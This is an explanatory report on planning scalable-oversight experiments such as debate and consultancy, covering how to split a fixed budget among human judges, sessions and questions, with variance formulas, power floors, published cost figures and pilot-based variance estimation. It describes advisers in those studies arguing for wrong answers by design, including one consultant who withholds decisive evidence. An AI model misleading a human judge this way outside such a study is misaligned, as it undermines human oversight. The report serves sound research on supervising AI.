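# Splitting a fixed budget between more human judges and more questions per judge in AI oversight studies

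## Judges, questions and statistical power in oversight studies

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor cannot fully check. Researchers have proposed several procedures that might let a person get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. To test these procedures, they choose questions whose answers they already know, recruit people who lack the knowledge to answer them alone, and count how often those people end up right. A judge is a person who decides which answer is correct, a question is one problem put to judges, a session is one judge deciding one question once, and the protocol is the procedure that governs what help the judge gets.

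Trained or expert judges are expensive, and most study budgets cover only a few hundred sessions. A planner with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between hiring more judges, giving each judge more work, and preparing more questions. The choice affects how precise the result is and how well it generalizes to other judges and questions.

### What an oversight study measures

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the judge two human or AI advisers who argue for opposite answers. The adviser with the true answer should have an advantage if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

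In consultancy, the judge hears from one consultant, who argues for one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their version, the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the correct answer, so a judge who always believes the consultant has an expected accuracy of 50%. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The set-up is artificial, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it is much like the common situation of a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

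Sandwiching is a broader design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried in 2022. Non-experts use a model to answer questions, and experts who know the answers check the result. The name comes from the model's place between people who know less than it and people who know more.

Michael and colleagues' data come from debates over questions about long science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. In one session, the question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted them as scapegoats for his own plans, and answer B was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

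The judge started at 50% for each debater. Debater A quoted a passage in which the arrested Cubans complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours disturbances near the United States. The judge moved to 70% for B, believing that A's evidence did not mention arms. A replied that it did, and showed that Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge then moved to 60% for A. In the third round, A quoted the lines in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car. The judge noted that A's evidence all came later in the story than B's and that B had not contested it, then put 99% on A, who was correct, and ended the debate.

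Another judge got the same question in a consultancy, where the consultant argued for B. The judge asked what evidence there might be for A. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, called A a tough sell, and never brought up the invoice in the car. The judge stayed near 50% for most of the eleven speeches and finished at 60% for B, the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand to illustrate the contrast, so the pair isn't evidence of how often debate does better. For that, they compared average accuracy, and judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The difference in judge accuracy between two protocols, here ten percentage points, is called the protocol effect, D, and the planner wants to measure it well.

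### Standard error and power

A repeat of the same study with other judges and other questions would give a somewhat different D. The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation that the estimate would show over many such repetitions. For the average of N independent outcomes it is

SE = s / √N,

where s is the standard deviation of a single outcome. If a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then s is 0.4 at an accuracy of 80%, and 100 independent sessions give a standard error of 0.04, or four percentage points. A comparison of two protocols with 100 sessions each carries the error of both averages, and its standard error is about 5.7 points.

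Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size. "Detects" usually means that the result passes a significance test that would give a false alarm 5% of the time if there were no effect. With a standard error of 5.7 points and a true effect of ten points, power is only about 40%. The usual target is 80%, which with these 200 sessions would require a true effect of about 16 points.

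Some oversight studies report a power analysis. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 participants for their first experiment, based on an analysis that gave 85% power to detect a small effect (0.2 standard deviations). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, calculated that they needed at least 200 participants for 80% power to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and the judges' prior beliefs. They list the effect size, significance threshold, target power and number of experimental groups as inputs, but not the number of questions, although their judges read debates on 100 different subtopics.

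The formula above also assumes that outcomes are independent. In most oversight studies they are not, because one judge decides many questions and one question often goes to several judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study and add checks to support their analysis. Whether the shared judges and questions matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Random factors, and crossed and nested designs

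Statisticians call a factor random when the items in the study are a sample of those the researcher might have used, and the conclusion should hold for others of the same kind. A factor is fixed when the conclusion concerns only the items in the study. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) sets out this distinction for psychology, and it applies directly to oversight studies. Protocol is a fixed factor, since a study comparing debate with consultancy draws conclusions only about those two protocols. Judges are a random factor in almost any study, because the conclusions should also hold for other people who might supervise future AI systems.

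Questions should normally be treated as random too, because most readers want to know whether debate helps with hard questions of a given type, not just whether it helps people understand Pashkov. A common analysis averages each judge's results over all questions and then compares the averages, which treats the questions as fixed. Judd and colleagues warn that researchers who do this and then generalise to new items get far more false positives than their significance level implies.

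Biologists have run into the same problem. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments in which researchers play recorded calls to primates, testing one animal 20 times with each of two calls gives a sample size of one. If a researcher tests 40 animals with two recordings, the conclusion covers those two recordings and not the types of call they represent. The guide is right about which conclusions the data support, but it is a little harsh about precision, since 20 trials measure that one animal better than two would.

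How researchers assign questions to judges also matters. In a crossed design, several judges answer the same questions, while in a nested design, each judge answers questions that no other judge sees. Crossing lets the analyst tell a hard question from a weak judge, because other judges have tried the same question. The course notes *Mixed effects* explain that if only one person answers each question, and only once, the analyst cannot separate variation between questions from the residual noise in single answers.

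Judges can likewise work under both protocols or under only one. Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate or consultancy, which keeps one session from influencing the next but means no judge can serve as their own comparison. When judges work under both protocols, a judge who has decided a question by debate cannot come to it fresh in a consultancy. The usual remedy is a counterbalanced design, in which half the judges take questions 1 to 5 by debate and 6 to 10 by consultancy, and the other half do the reverse. Every judge and every question then appears under both protocols, and no judge sees a question twice.

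### Two hundred sessions, divided two ways

With a budget of 200 sessions, a planner could hire 20 judges and give each the same 10 questions, or hire 5 judges and give each the same 40. If J is the number of judges, m the number of sessions per judge and K the number of distinct questions, the first plan has J = 20 and m = K = 10, and the second has J = 5 and m = K = 40.

| Plan | J | m | K | Total sessions | Data from any one judge | Data from any one question |
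|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 × 40 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 200 | 20% | 2.5% |

A plan with 20 judges answering 10 questions each and a plan with 5 judges answering 40 each both yield 200 data points, and the simple formula gives both the same standard error. But if one of five judges is unusually good at following debates, that person supplies a fifth of the evidence, and researchers have only four others to compare them with. With 20 judges, the same person supplies a twentieth. A defective question does more damage in the plan with more judges, where it spoils 20 sessions instead of 5.

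Both problems appeared in Michael and colleagues' study. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, compared with an average accuracy of 84%. Some of that is luck, since they were singled out for having the best scores. Debaters who had read the whole story rated the official answer more likely wrong than right 3% of the time, and called it a toss-up another 10% of the time.

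So the 20 × 10 plan better supports claims about new judges, and the 5 × 40 plan better supports claims about new questions. Published studies vary widely in how many judgments they collect per person. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions from 19 participants, about 22 each, while Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from 507 people.

### What an extra dollar can buy

"More data" can mean another judge, another session for an existing judge, or another distinct question. Planners easily confuse these because a single purchase often includes more than one of them.

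Adding a judge raises J. The cost includes recruiting and training the person and paying for their sessions, of which there are ten in the 20 × 10 plan. These sessions provide data on how one more person responds to the protocols, but not on how the protocols would perform on an eleventh question.

Adding a session for an existing judge raises m. This is usually the cheapest option because no one has to be recruited or trained. The question must be new to the judge, but other judges may have already answered it, in which case K does not change. Such a session averages out some of the random variation in individual verdicts and adds information about a judge and a question already in the study.

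Adding a distinct question raises K, but someone has to write or find it, check that the official answer is right, and prepare the advisers. In Michael and colleagues' study, two or three participants usually had to read a story of about 28,000 characters before anyone could debate a question on it. An old argument from social psychology supports doing this extra work. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argued that researchers need several instances of a category whenever the instances might differ, as questions about long stories surely do.

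The phrase "more questions per judge" can mean extra sessions on questions already in the study or on questions that are new to every judge. The number of questions can also change while the number of sessions stays the same. If 20 judges complete 10 sessions each, they could all share the same 10 questions, or each could have their own 10, for 200 in all. The second design samples questions far more widely but loses the overlap that lets an analyst tell hard questions from weak judges.

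The best way to spend the budget depends on variances and on prices, which differ greatly between designs. In Michael and colleagues' study, each extra human debate session required the work of two debaters and a judge. Carro and colleagues had an AI model write the debates in advance and recruited judges through Prolific, an online panel, so an extra session on an existing debate costs only the judge's pay.

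The variances describe how much results differ between judges, between questions and between sessions. For a comparison of protocols, variation in the protocol effect itself matters most. A judge who is right 95% of the time under both debate and consultancy shows no protocol effect, while one who is right 95% of the time with debate and 60% with consultancy shows a large one. The judge-by-protocol variance measures how much this effect differs between judges, and the question-by-protocol variance measures how much it differs between questions. Session noise is the variation that remains in a single session after accounting for the judge and the question.

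Five judges with 40 questions each would measure D at least as well as 20 judges with 10 each if every judge gained equally from debate, and the planner could save the cost of recruiting the other 15. But if judges differed widely in how much they gained, adding questions would not make up for having only five judges.

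## How judges and questions each limit precision

Results from the same judge's sessions are correlated because they all reflect one person's skill, so the simple formula s / √N overstates a study's precision.

### The design effect

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, the share of outcome variance that a judge's sessions have in common. At an accuracy of 80%, the total variance of a verdict is s² = 0.16. An ICC of 0.10 means that 0.016 of that variance comes from differences between judges, so their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Roughly two judges in three would have a true accuracy between 67% and 93%.

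The loss of precision follows from adding up one judge's m verdicts. The variance of the sum contains m terms of s², one for each verdict, and m(m − 1) terms of ρs², one for each ordered pair of different verdicts. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the judge's average, and averaging over J independent judges divides it by J again:

variance of the overall average = (s² / N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of sessions by it gives the effective number of sessions, which is how many independent sessions would give the same precision.

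With ρ = 0.10, the plan with 20 judges and 10 sessions each has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9, so its 200 sessions give about as much precision as 105 independent ones. The plan with 5 judges and 40 sessions each has a design effect of 1 + 39 × 0.10 = 4.9, so its 200 sessions give about as much precision as 41 independent ones. The standard error of average accuracy is 3.9 points in the first plan and 6.3 in the second, while the simple formula gives 2.8 for both.

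Additional sessions from the same judges add less and less precision. As m grows, the effective number of sessions approaches J/ρ, so if ρ = 0.1, five judges can never supply more than the equivalent of 50 independent sessions.

Shared questions reduce precision in the same way. If every judge answers every question, and questions have their own ICC, ρ_K, the design effect becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ + (J − 1)ρ_K. With both correlations at 0.10, the design effect is 3.8 for the 20 × 10 plan and 5.3 for the 5 × 40 plan, which gives about 53 and 38 effective sessions. The plan with more judges is still more precise, but its advantage is much smaller because it uses only ten questions.

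The analysis so far concerns average accuracy under one protocol. It also applies to the protocol effect D when each judge works under only one protocol. When each judge splits sessions equally between debate and consultancy, a skilled judge raises both averages equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. In the variance of D, pairs of a judge's sessions under different protocols enter with a minus sign, and they slightly outnumber pairs under the same protocol. If all judges gain equally from debate, the design effect for D is 1 − ρ, or 0.9. The usual formula would give 4.9 for the 5 × 40 plan, overstating the variance more than fivefold.

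### Judges under one protocol and judges under both

Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time with debate and 85% with consultancy, while a weaker judge is right 75% of the time with debate and 65% with consultancy. Both gain 10 points from debate. If the stronger judge gets only debates and the weaker one only consultancies, debate appears to raise accuracy by 30 points. If they swap protocols, debate appears to lower it by 10 points. If both judges work under both protocols, the comparison gives the correct difference of 10 points.

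Judd and colleagues list the variances that enter the standard error of a comparison for every common way of assigning people and items to two conditions. Two of their designs suit most oversight studies. In design (a), half of the judges work under each protocol, and every question appears under both. The variance of the estimated protocol effect is

(a) 4σ_J²/J + τ_K²/K + 4σ²/N.

In design (b), the counterbalanced one, every judge and every question appears equally often under both protocols, and the variance is

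(b) τ_J²/J + τ_K²/K + 4σ²/N.

Here σ_J² is the variance of true accuracy between judges within one arm of the study, τ_J² and τ_K² are the judge-by-protocol and question-by-protocol variances, and σ² is session noise. Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their variance for differences in the effect is a quarter of τ². Numbers moved between this report's formulas and their power calculator have to be converted.

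The judge term in (a) comes from comparing two independent groups of J/2 judges. Each group's average has a variance of σ_J²/(J/2), and the variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of the two, 4σ_J²/J. In (b), each judge provides a separate estimate of the protocol effect, which is that judge's accuracy with debate minus their accuracy with consultancy. The subtraction removes the judge's general skill and leaves how much that judge gains from debate. The average of J such gains has a variance of τ_J²/J.

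In both designs, the question term comes from variation in how much debate helps on different questions. A question that is 20 points harder than average lowers debate and consultancy accuracy alike, so its difficulty cancels in the difference between them. But a question on which debate helps by 30 points instead of 10 raises the estimate for every judge who answers it, so adding more judges on the same question cannot average this away.

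Session noise includes luck, lapses of attention and the fit between a particular judge and question, as when a judge happens to know the subject. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial for psychologists, notes that a counterbalanced design with one answer per person and item cannot separate that fit from the other session noise. Each side of the comparison has N/2 sessions, so session noise with variance σ² adds 2σ²/N to the variance of each side's mean and 4σ²/N to the variance of the difference.

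Differences in judges' skill cancel on the percentage-point scale only if judges have room to improve. A judge who is right 95% of the time with consultancy can gain at most five points from debate, while one who is right 60% of the time can gain up to 40. Differences in skill therefore create some differences in the protocol effect, which remain in τ_J².

To show how large the terms are, this example assumes s² = 0.16 and an ICC of 0.10 each for judges and questions, which leaves σ² = 0.128. It also assumes that the protocol effect has a standard deviation of 15 points between judges (τ_J = 0.15) and 20 points between questions (τ_K = 0.20). The next step in planning is to replace these illustrative values with estimates.

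| Plan | Design | Judge term | Question term | Session term | Standard error of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 10 | (a) one protocol per judge | 0.0032 | 0.0040 | 0.0026 | 9.9 points |
| 5 × 40 | (a) one protocol per judge | 0.0128 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 12.8 points |
| 20 × 10 | (b) both protocols | 0.0011 | 0.0040 | 0.0026 | 8.8 points |
| 5 × 40 | (b) both protocols | 0.0045 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 9.0 points |

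(The second row treats five judges as if they could form two equal groups. With two in one group and three in the other, the standard error is about 13.0.)

The design effect suggested that 5 judges answering 40 questions each would give far less precise results than 20 judges answering 10 each. The 5-judge plan is clearly less precise when each judge works under one protocol, but the two plans are nearly equal when judges work under both. Precision is limited mainly by the number of questions in the 20-judge plan and by the number of judges in the 5-judge plan. All four standard errors are well above the 5.7 points given by the simple formula, and a true effect of ten points would usually go undetected with any of them.

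Design (b) is at least as precise as design (a) with the same numbers of judges and questions, because σ_J² equals the variance of general skill plus τ_J²/4. The judge term in (a) therefore exceeds the one in (b) by four times the skill variance divided by J. Judd and colleagues accordingly advise researchers to put people and items under both conditions whenever they can. They also raise practical objections to doing so, since the order of the conditions may matter, one condition may affect behaviour in the next, and participants may guess what the study is about. For example, a judge who has just watched two debaters expose each other's tricks may well be more suspicious of the next consultant, so the consultancy results would no longer describe ordinary consultancy.

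### Minimum numbers of judges and questions

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a result significant when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, since a normally distributed estimate falls less than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 80% of the time. The effect must therefore be at least 2.8 standard errors, or

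variance of the estimate ≤ (D / 2.8)².

In design (b), the variance of the estimate can never be smaller than τ_J²/J, even with unlimited questions and sessions. Nor can it be smaller than τ_K²/K, even with unlimited judges. Each term on its own must fit under the limit, which gives two floors:

J > (2.8 τ_J / D)² and K > (2.8 τ_K / D)².

For a protocol effect of ten points with τ_J = 0.15, the judge floor is 4.2² = 17.6, so the study needs at least 18 judges. With τ_K = 0.20, the question floor is 5.6² = 31.4, so it needs at least 32 questions. The 20 × 10 plan has too few questions and the 5 × 40 plan has too few judges, so neither can reach 80% power by adding sessions with the same judges and questions.

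Meeting both floors is still not enough, because the terms add up. A study with exactly 18 judges and 32 questions would have a power of only about 50%, even if session noise were zero. Dividing formula (b) by (D / 2.8)² turns the requirement into a sum of shares. With the same illustrative values it reads

17.6/J + 31.4/K + 401/N ≤ 1.

With 40 judges and 80 questions, the first two fractions sum to 0.83, and the study needs about 2,400 sessions, or 60 per judge, to keep the noise term within the remainder. With 60 judges and 120 questions, they sum to 0.56, and 960 sessions, or 16 per judge, are enough. These figures hold even if judges answer different questions, provided that each judge's sessions and each question's sessions are split evenly between the protocols. Which combination costs least depends on prices.

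The floors are inversely proportional to the square of the effect. For an effect of five points they rise to 71 judges and 126 questions, and for one of 20 points they fall to 5 and 8. If each judge works under only one protocol, differences in judges' general skill also matter, and the judge floor for ten points becomes (2 × 2.8 σ_J / D)², or 51 judges instead of 18. The smallest floors are too low, because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes a normal distribution and a study with five judges needs a larger multiplier.

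### Why power levels off

The number of questions, or items, also limits precision in psychology experiments where many participants respond to a few words, faces or stories. In 2014, Judd and two colleagues showed that a large number of participants does not guarantee adequate power when participants and items are both random. The three later wrote that many researchers expect it to. In designs where everyone responds to the same items, power typically approaches a maximum below 1 as the number of participants grows, and this maximum may be low when there are few items.

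Their 2017 review plots an example with between 4 and 4,096 participants. Each participant responds to every item, but each item appears in only one of the two conditions, as if some questions went only to debate and others only to consultancy. The true effect is half a standard deviation, which psychologists call medium. Items account for 30% of the total variance, residual noise for 30%, participants' general level for 20%, differences in how participants respond to the condition for 10%, and particular pairings of participant and item for 10%. Calculated from the review's formula, the maximum power is about 20% with 8 items and about 70% with 32, however many participants there are. When items account for only 10% of the variance, a study with 32 items can detect the effect nearly every time, but one with 8 items still misses it more often than not.

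Counterbalancing raises these limits because item difficulty cancels out when the conditions are compared. If differences in the effect between items make up a third of the item variance (10% of the total variance) and difficulty makes up the rest, maximum power with 8 items rises from about 20% to just under 50%.

An effect of half a standard deviation is large for an oversight study. With s = 0.4, it is 20 percentage points, twice the difference between debate and consultancy that Michael and colleagues found.

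The 2014 article came with an online calculator, and other researchers have used its default variance shares when they had no estimates of their own. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, a study of moral judgment, used them for a counterbalanced design with 120 participants and 60 stimuli, and calculated that the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power was 0.28 standard deviations. Formula (b) gives the same figure if differences in the effect between participants make up 10% of the variance, differences in the effect between stimuli another 10%, and session noise 40%. On these assumptions, the 60 stimuli contribute about 65% of the variance of the estimate, the 120 participants 33%, and noise in the 7,200 responses 2%. Doubling the participants would lower the smallest detectable effect to 0.26, while doubling the stimuli would lower it to 0.23.

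For judges with s = 0.4, an effect of 0.28 is about 11 percentage points. An oversight study would need 7,200 sessions from 120 judges to detect an effect as large as the one Michael and colleagues reported, or slightly larger. This estimate depends on the defaults being right. The default share of 10% corresponds to τ = 0.25, so the calculation assumes that a judge's gain from debate typically differs from the average by 25 percentage points, and that the gain on a question does too.

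In real experiments, the effect can vary far less between participants and between items than a 10% share implies. In the worked example of *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, differences in the effect between participants make up about 0.08% of the variance, differences between items make up 0.06%, and residual noise makes up 65%. With shares this small, the floors would hardly matter, and a researcher could gain precision by collecting more responses from the people and items already in the study. A planner who relies on a default may therefore include far too many or far too few questions, so it is worth running a pilot first.

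*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* contrasts social psychology, where many participants do a few trials each, with psychophysics, where a few participants do many, and concludes that adding participants gives the greatest statistical power. This is because, in formula (b), adding a judge who does m sessions reduces both the judge term and the session term, while adding m sessions from existing judges reduces only the session term. This conclusion does not account for the cost of judges and sessions, and neither option reduces the question term unless some of the questions are new.

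### More questions from the same sessions

Because the question term depends on K, not N, a planner can often improve precision without adding sessions. In the 20 × 10 plan, giving each judge ten private questions instead of ten shared ones lowers the standard error of D from 8.8 to 6.3 points with the illustrative values. Each question then appears under only one protocol, so its difficulty no longer cancels out, but averaging over 200 questions keeps the resulting error small.

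Judd and colleagues state that a design with separate items for each person is always more powerful than one with shared items, provided that both designs collect the same number of responses per person and relate people and items to the conditions in the same way. Oversight studies don't quite meet the second condition, because a question that only one judge sees once cannot appear under both protocols. Sharing questions among judges would be better if the questions differed greatly in difficulty but hardly at all in how much debate helped.

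Researchers may not be able to find 200 good questions. As a compromise, Judd and colleagues suggest dividing participants into groups and giving each group its own items. In their example, 30 people who give 15 responses each could share 15 items, have 450 between them, or work in three groups of ten with 45 items in total. For the 20 judges, five groups of four with ten questions per group would use 50 questions. Within each group, two judges take half of the questions by debate and the other two take the same questions by consultancy, so judge skill and question difficulty both cancel out. The standard error is 6.7 points, which means the first 40 additional questions bring about 85% of the improvement that 190 would bring.

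### When questions can count as fixed

Treating the questions as fixed removes τ_K²/K from the formula, which also removes the floor on K. For the 20 × 10 plan in design (b), the reported standard error drops from 8.8 to 6.1 points, although the data are the same. But the study then supports a narrower claim. As Wolsiefer explains in work on implicit measures, the results extend to other samples of participants only if those participants respond to exactly the same stimuli.

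Sometimes a researcher only needs a claim about the specific questions tested. A company might have a fixed test of 50 questions that every new oversight procedure must pass, and want to know which of two procedures makes judges more accurate on that test. One well-understood set of questions is also enough for a researcher who only wants to show that debate can help somewhere. Researchers often treat questions as fixed because they have too few to estimate τ_K², but that is a poor reason if they still draw conclusions about hard questions in general.

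It is a mistake to analyse the questions as fixed and then describe the result as if they were random. Suppose that debate has no average benefit over all questions of some type, but its effect varies between questions with τ_K = 0.20. In a sample of ten questions, the helpful and harmful effects will rarely cancel exactly. With 20 judges, an analyst who omits this variation reports a standard error of 6.1 points when the real one is 8.8, and gets a significant result about 18% of the time instead of 5%. If 100 judges answer the same ten questions, the reported standard error falls to 2.7 points while the real one is 6.9, and the false-positive rate rises to about 44%. Adding judges makes the problem worse because it gives a more precise estimate of debate's average effect on those ten questions, which the analyst then wrongly attributes to the whole type.

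Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* show inflation of this size. They examined two standard tests in language experiments, one that averages over items and one that averages over participants. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate of either test was at least ten times the intended rate. They also found that tests that allow for both kinds of variation are very conservative when there is little variation of one kind, so a planner who includes a random factor that hardly varies may miss real effects.

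Allowing for difficulty alone doesn't solve the problem. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) criticise the common practice of using statistical models that include overall differences between participants and between items, but not differences in how they respond to the condition. Their theoretical analysis and simulations show that this can severely inflate the false-positive rate. In an oversight study, such a model would allow some questions to be harder than others but would treat debate as equally helpful on all of them. For the 20 × 10 plan with the values above, the false-positive rate would be roughly 23%.

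The research-methods blog Data Colada disputes the emphasis on large item samples. It argues that five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations, that how researchers choose them is crucial, and that the average effect is not what matters most. The argument is about internal validity, or whether the manipulation itself caused the difference. It is a fair criticism of any calculation with τ_K, which assumes that the study's questions are a random sample from some larger set. Researchers usually pick questions because they are hard, have a clear answer and suit the protocol, and 300 questions chosen to favor debate are worse than ten chosen fairly. But careful choice doesn't remove the floor for a study that reports an average protocol effect and applies it to new questions, because the average would still shift with another ten fairly chosen questions.

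A replication that recruits new judges but reuses the original questions will probably reproduce whatever was peculiar about those questions. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends using a new but comparable set of stimuli, often larger than the original.

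## Estimating costs and variances before the study

To divide a budget, a planner needs prices for judges, sessions and questions, and estimates of the variances that were assumed in the examples so far. Published oversight studies provide some of both, but rarely in the form the formulas require.

### What belongs in each price

If c_J is the price of adding a judge, c_s the price of a session and c_K the price of a question, the study costs

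C = J·c_J + N·c_s + K·c_K.

Planners can sort costs by whether they recur with each new judge, each new session or each new question. The cost of a judge covers recruitment, screening, training and any background tests, including money spent on people who fail the screening or drop out. The cost of a session covers the judge's pay for one question, platform fees and the work of any human advisers. A planner who expects to discard one session in ten should raise this cost by about 11%. The cost of a question covers writing or finding it, checking the official answer and preparing the material that advisers need. Some costs, such as building the website, don't depend on the split, so the planner subtracts them from the budget first.

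The cost of the advisers' work can be counted per session or per question, depending on the study's design. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy with AI advisers on questions about science fiction stories. In its static debates, the judge read a finished transcript, which any number of judges can share, so the cost is per question. In its interactive debates, the judge could put questions to the debaters between rounds, so each session needs its own transcript and the cost is per session.

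### Published prices for judges and sessions

Screening can make judges expensive even when their pay is low. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people on Prolific, shortlisted 158 and kept 68, half from each group. The survey cost $1,973.33 ($1,480 in pay and $493.33 in fees), or about $3 per person surveyed and $29 per judge kept. They later chose 51 of the 68 to judge debates as well as consultancies, so the survey cost about $39 for each of those 51 judges.

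Their sessions lasted about 11 minutes. At the survey's pay rate of roughly $16 an hour, plus fees of one third, each session would cost about $3.90, so adding a judge would cost as much as seven more sessions. But the next judge may cost more than the average if one of the two camps is hard to find.

Training has a similar effect. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each judge questioned an AI model about four problems. The median judge spent 18 minutes on a tutorial, 29 minutes on the four problems and 18 minutes on tests of numeracy and reasoning. The pay was £18.16, or about 28 pence a minute, so the tutorial and tests cost about £10 per judge and each problem cost about £2. A planner could halve this £10 by dropping the tests. Neither of the two test scores in the main statistical models significantly predicted any outcome.

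Their second study had a very different balance. Over several weeks, each judge read an AI model's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. Half of the judges also got research guidelines written by the model. Judges earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48. A second wave of judges received another $20 for reading the instructions, plus a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. At 75% accuracy, the bonus raises the average cost per question to about $28.

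All 106 judges had already completed a small version of the task that satisfied a project manager or the lead researcher, and the cost per judge should include that trial. But even if the trial had cost $100 per judge, recruiting and training a judge would have cost less than a tenth of what a judge in the second wave earned.

| Study | Price of a judge | Price of a session | Sessions for the price of one judge |
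|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | $29 | $3.90 (at the survey's pay rate) | 7 |
| Recchia and colleagues, study 1 | £10 | £2 | 5 |
| The same without the tests | £5 | £2 | 2.5 |
| Recchia and colleagues, study 2, second wave | $20 plus the trial task | $28 | 0.7 plus the trial task |

The choice between judges and sessions depends more on the ratio in the last column than on the prices themselves. That ratio ranges from under one to seven across only two papers, so a planner should check that another study's screening, training and session length are similar before borrowing its ratio.

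Developing the protocol can cost more than running the main study. Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 judges and kept 21, so the cost of each judge includes training about 1.4 people. The project collected 6,476 judgments in over 1,000 hours of judges' time, but only 953 came from the test phase. Another 2,362 came from five weeks of trial runs, in which the researchers changed prompts, word limits and debater models, and 999 came from judges who saw no arguments or who judged weaker models.

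While the protocol was still changing, the project needed about two and a half judgments for every one in the main comparison. These trial runs also used 144 questions, about three times the 47 in the test phase, because no judge could see the same question twice. A planner with an untested protocol should set aside money and questions for trial runs before calculating any split. If the trial runs use the same kind of judges as the main study, their data can also be used to estimate variances.

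### Published prices for questions

Questions cost little when they come from an existing dataset. Khan and colleagues took questions from QuALITY, a public reading-comprehension dataset. They kept only hard questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the official answer and called it unambiguous. Rahman and colleagues took claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, then screened them with an AI model and by hand, leaving 121. They also collected web pages for each claim that the advisers could cite. In both cases, adding a question mostly takes a few minutes of a researcher's time, until the dataset runs out.

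Specialist questions take more work. Recchia and colleagues used questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For the second study, an expert wrote the Lojban questions from scratch. In the other subjects, experts helped reword existing questions so that judges couldn't find the answers by searching for the text, and then verified the answers. Experts also rated how useful the AI-written research guidelines, about six per question, would be to a non-expert.

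A planner can estimate the cost of new questions from hours and pay. Suppose that experts earn $80 an hour, that one needs 90 minutes to write a question, and that two others need 30 minutes each to check it. The question costs $200. If a quarter of the questions fail the check, each usable one costs about $267, as much as nine or ten sessions at $28 or nearly 70 sessions at $3.90. The planner can replace these assumed hours and rates with real figures by timing the experts on the first ten questions.

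Questions can be expensive individually and still cost less in total than the judges. In the second study, 48 questions at $267 each would have cost about $12,800, while the judges' basic pay for 5,088 sessions came to about $89,000.

### Estimating variances from a pilot

The by-protocol variances, τ_J² for judges and τ_K² for questions, matter most because extra sessions can't reduce their contribution, but studies report them least. Rahman and colleagues' statistical models allow some judges to be better than others, but treat all claims as equally hard and don't let the benefit of debate vary between judges in the same belief group. The main model in the second study by Recchia and colleagues includes overall differences between judges and between questions, but no differences in the protocol effect. Each judge in that study worked under only one protocol, so the data can't separate a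 judge's gain from the judge's skill. But every question appeared under both protocols, so the raw data would give a good estimate of τ_K².

A counterbalanced pilot can supply both. For each judge, the analyst subtracts accuracy in consultancy from accuracy in debate. The analyst then measures how much these gains vary among judges who took the same questions under the same protocols, so that a hard set of questions shifts all of their gains equally. Session noise adds 4σ²/m to the variance of each gain, which gives

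observed variance of gains = τ_J² + 4σ²/m.

Subtracting 4σ²/m leaves the estimate of τ_J². The same method estimates τ_K² from each question's accuracy under the two protocols, with the number of sessions per question in place of m.

Without the subtraction, the estimate can be far too high. With the illustrative values σ² = 0.128 and τ_J = 0.15, a pilot with ten sessions per judge adds noise with a variance of 0.051 to each judge's gain, more than twice the true variance of 0.0225. The observed gains then have a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with 15 for the true gains. A planner who used the raw figure would conclude that detecting a ten-point effect requires at least 58 judges instead of 18.

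The subtraction removes the bias but leaves a very imprecise estimate. If the pilot has 20 judges, the standard error of the estimated τ_J² is about 0.025, which is larger than the true value. Nearly one in five such pilots would produce a negative estimate. With 40 sessions per judge, the standard error falls to 0.012, but that is still half the true value, and the pilot then needs 800 sessions.

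Most analysts would use a mixed model, which estimates all the variances together and copes with unequal numbers of sessions. In the notation of common statistical software, the model is

correct ~ protocol + (1 + protocol | judge) + (1 + protocol | question).

The 1 in each bracket allows for general differences in skill or difficulty, and "protocol" allows the protocol effect to differ. Leaving out "protocol" sets τ_J² or τ_K² to zero without testing whether it is zero.

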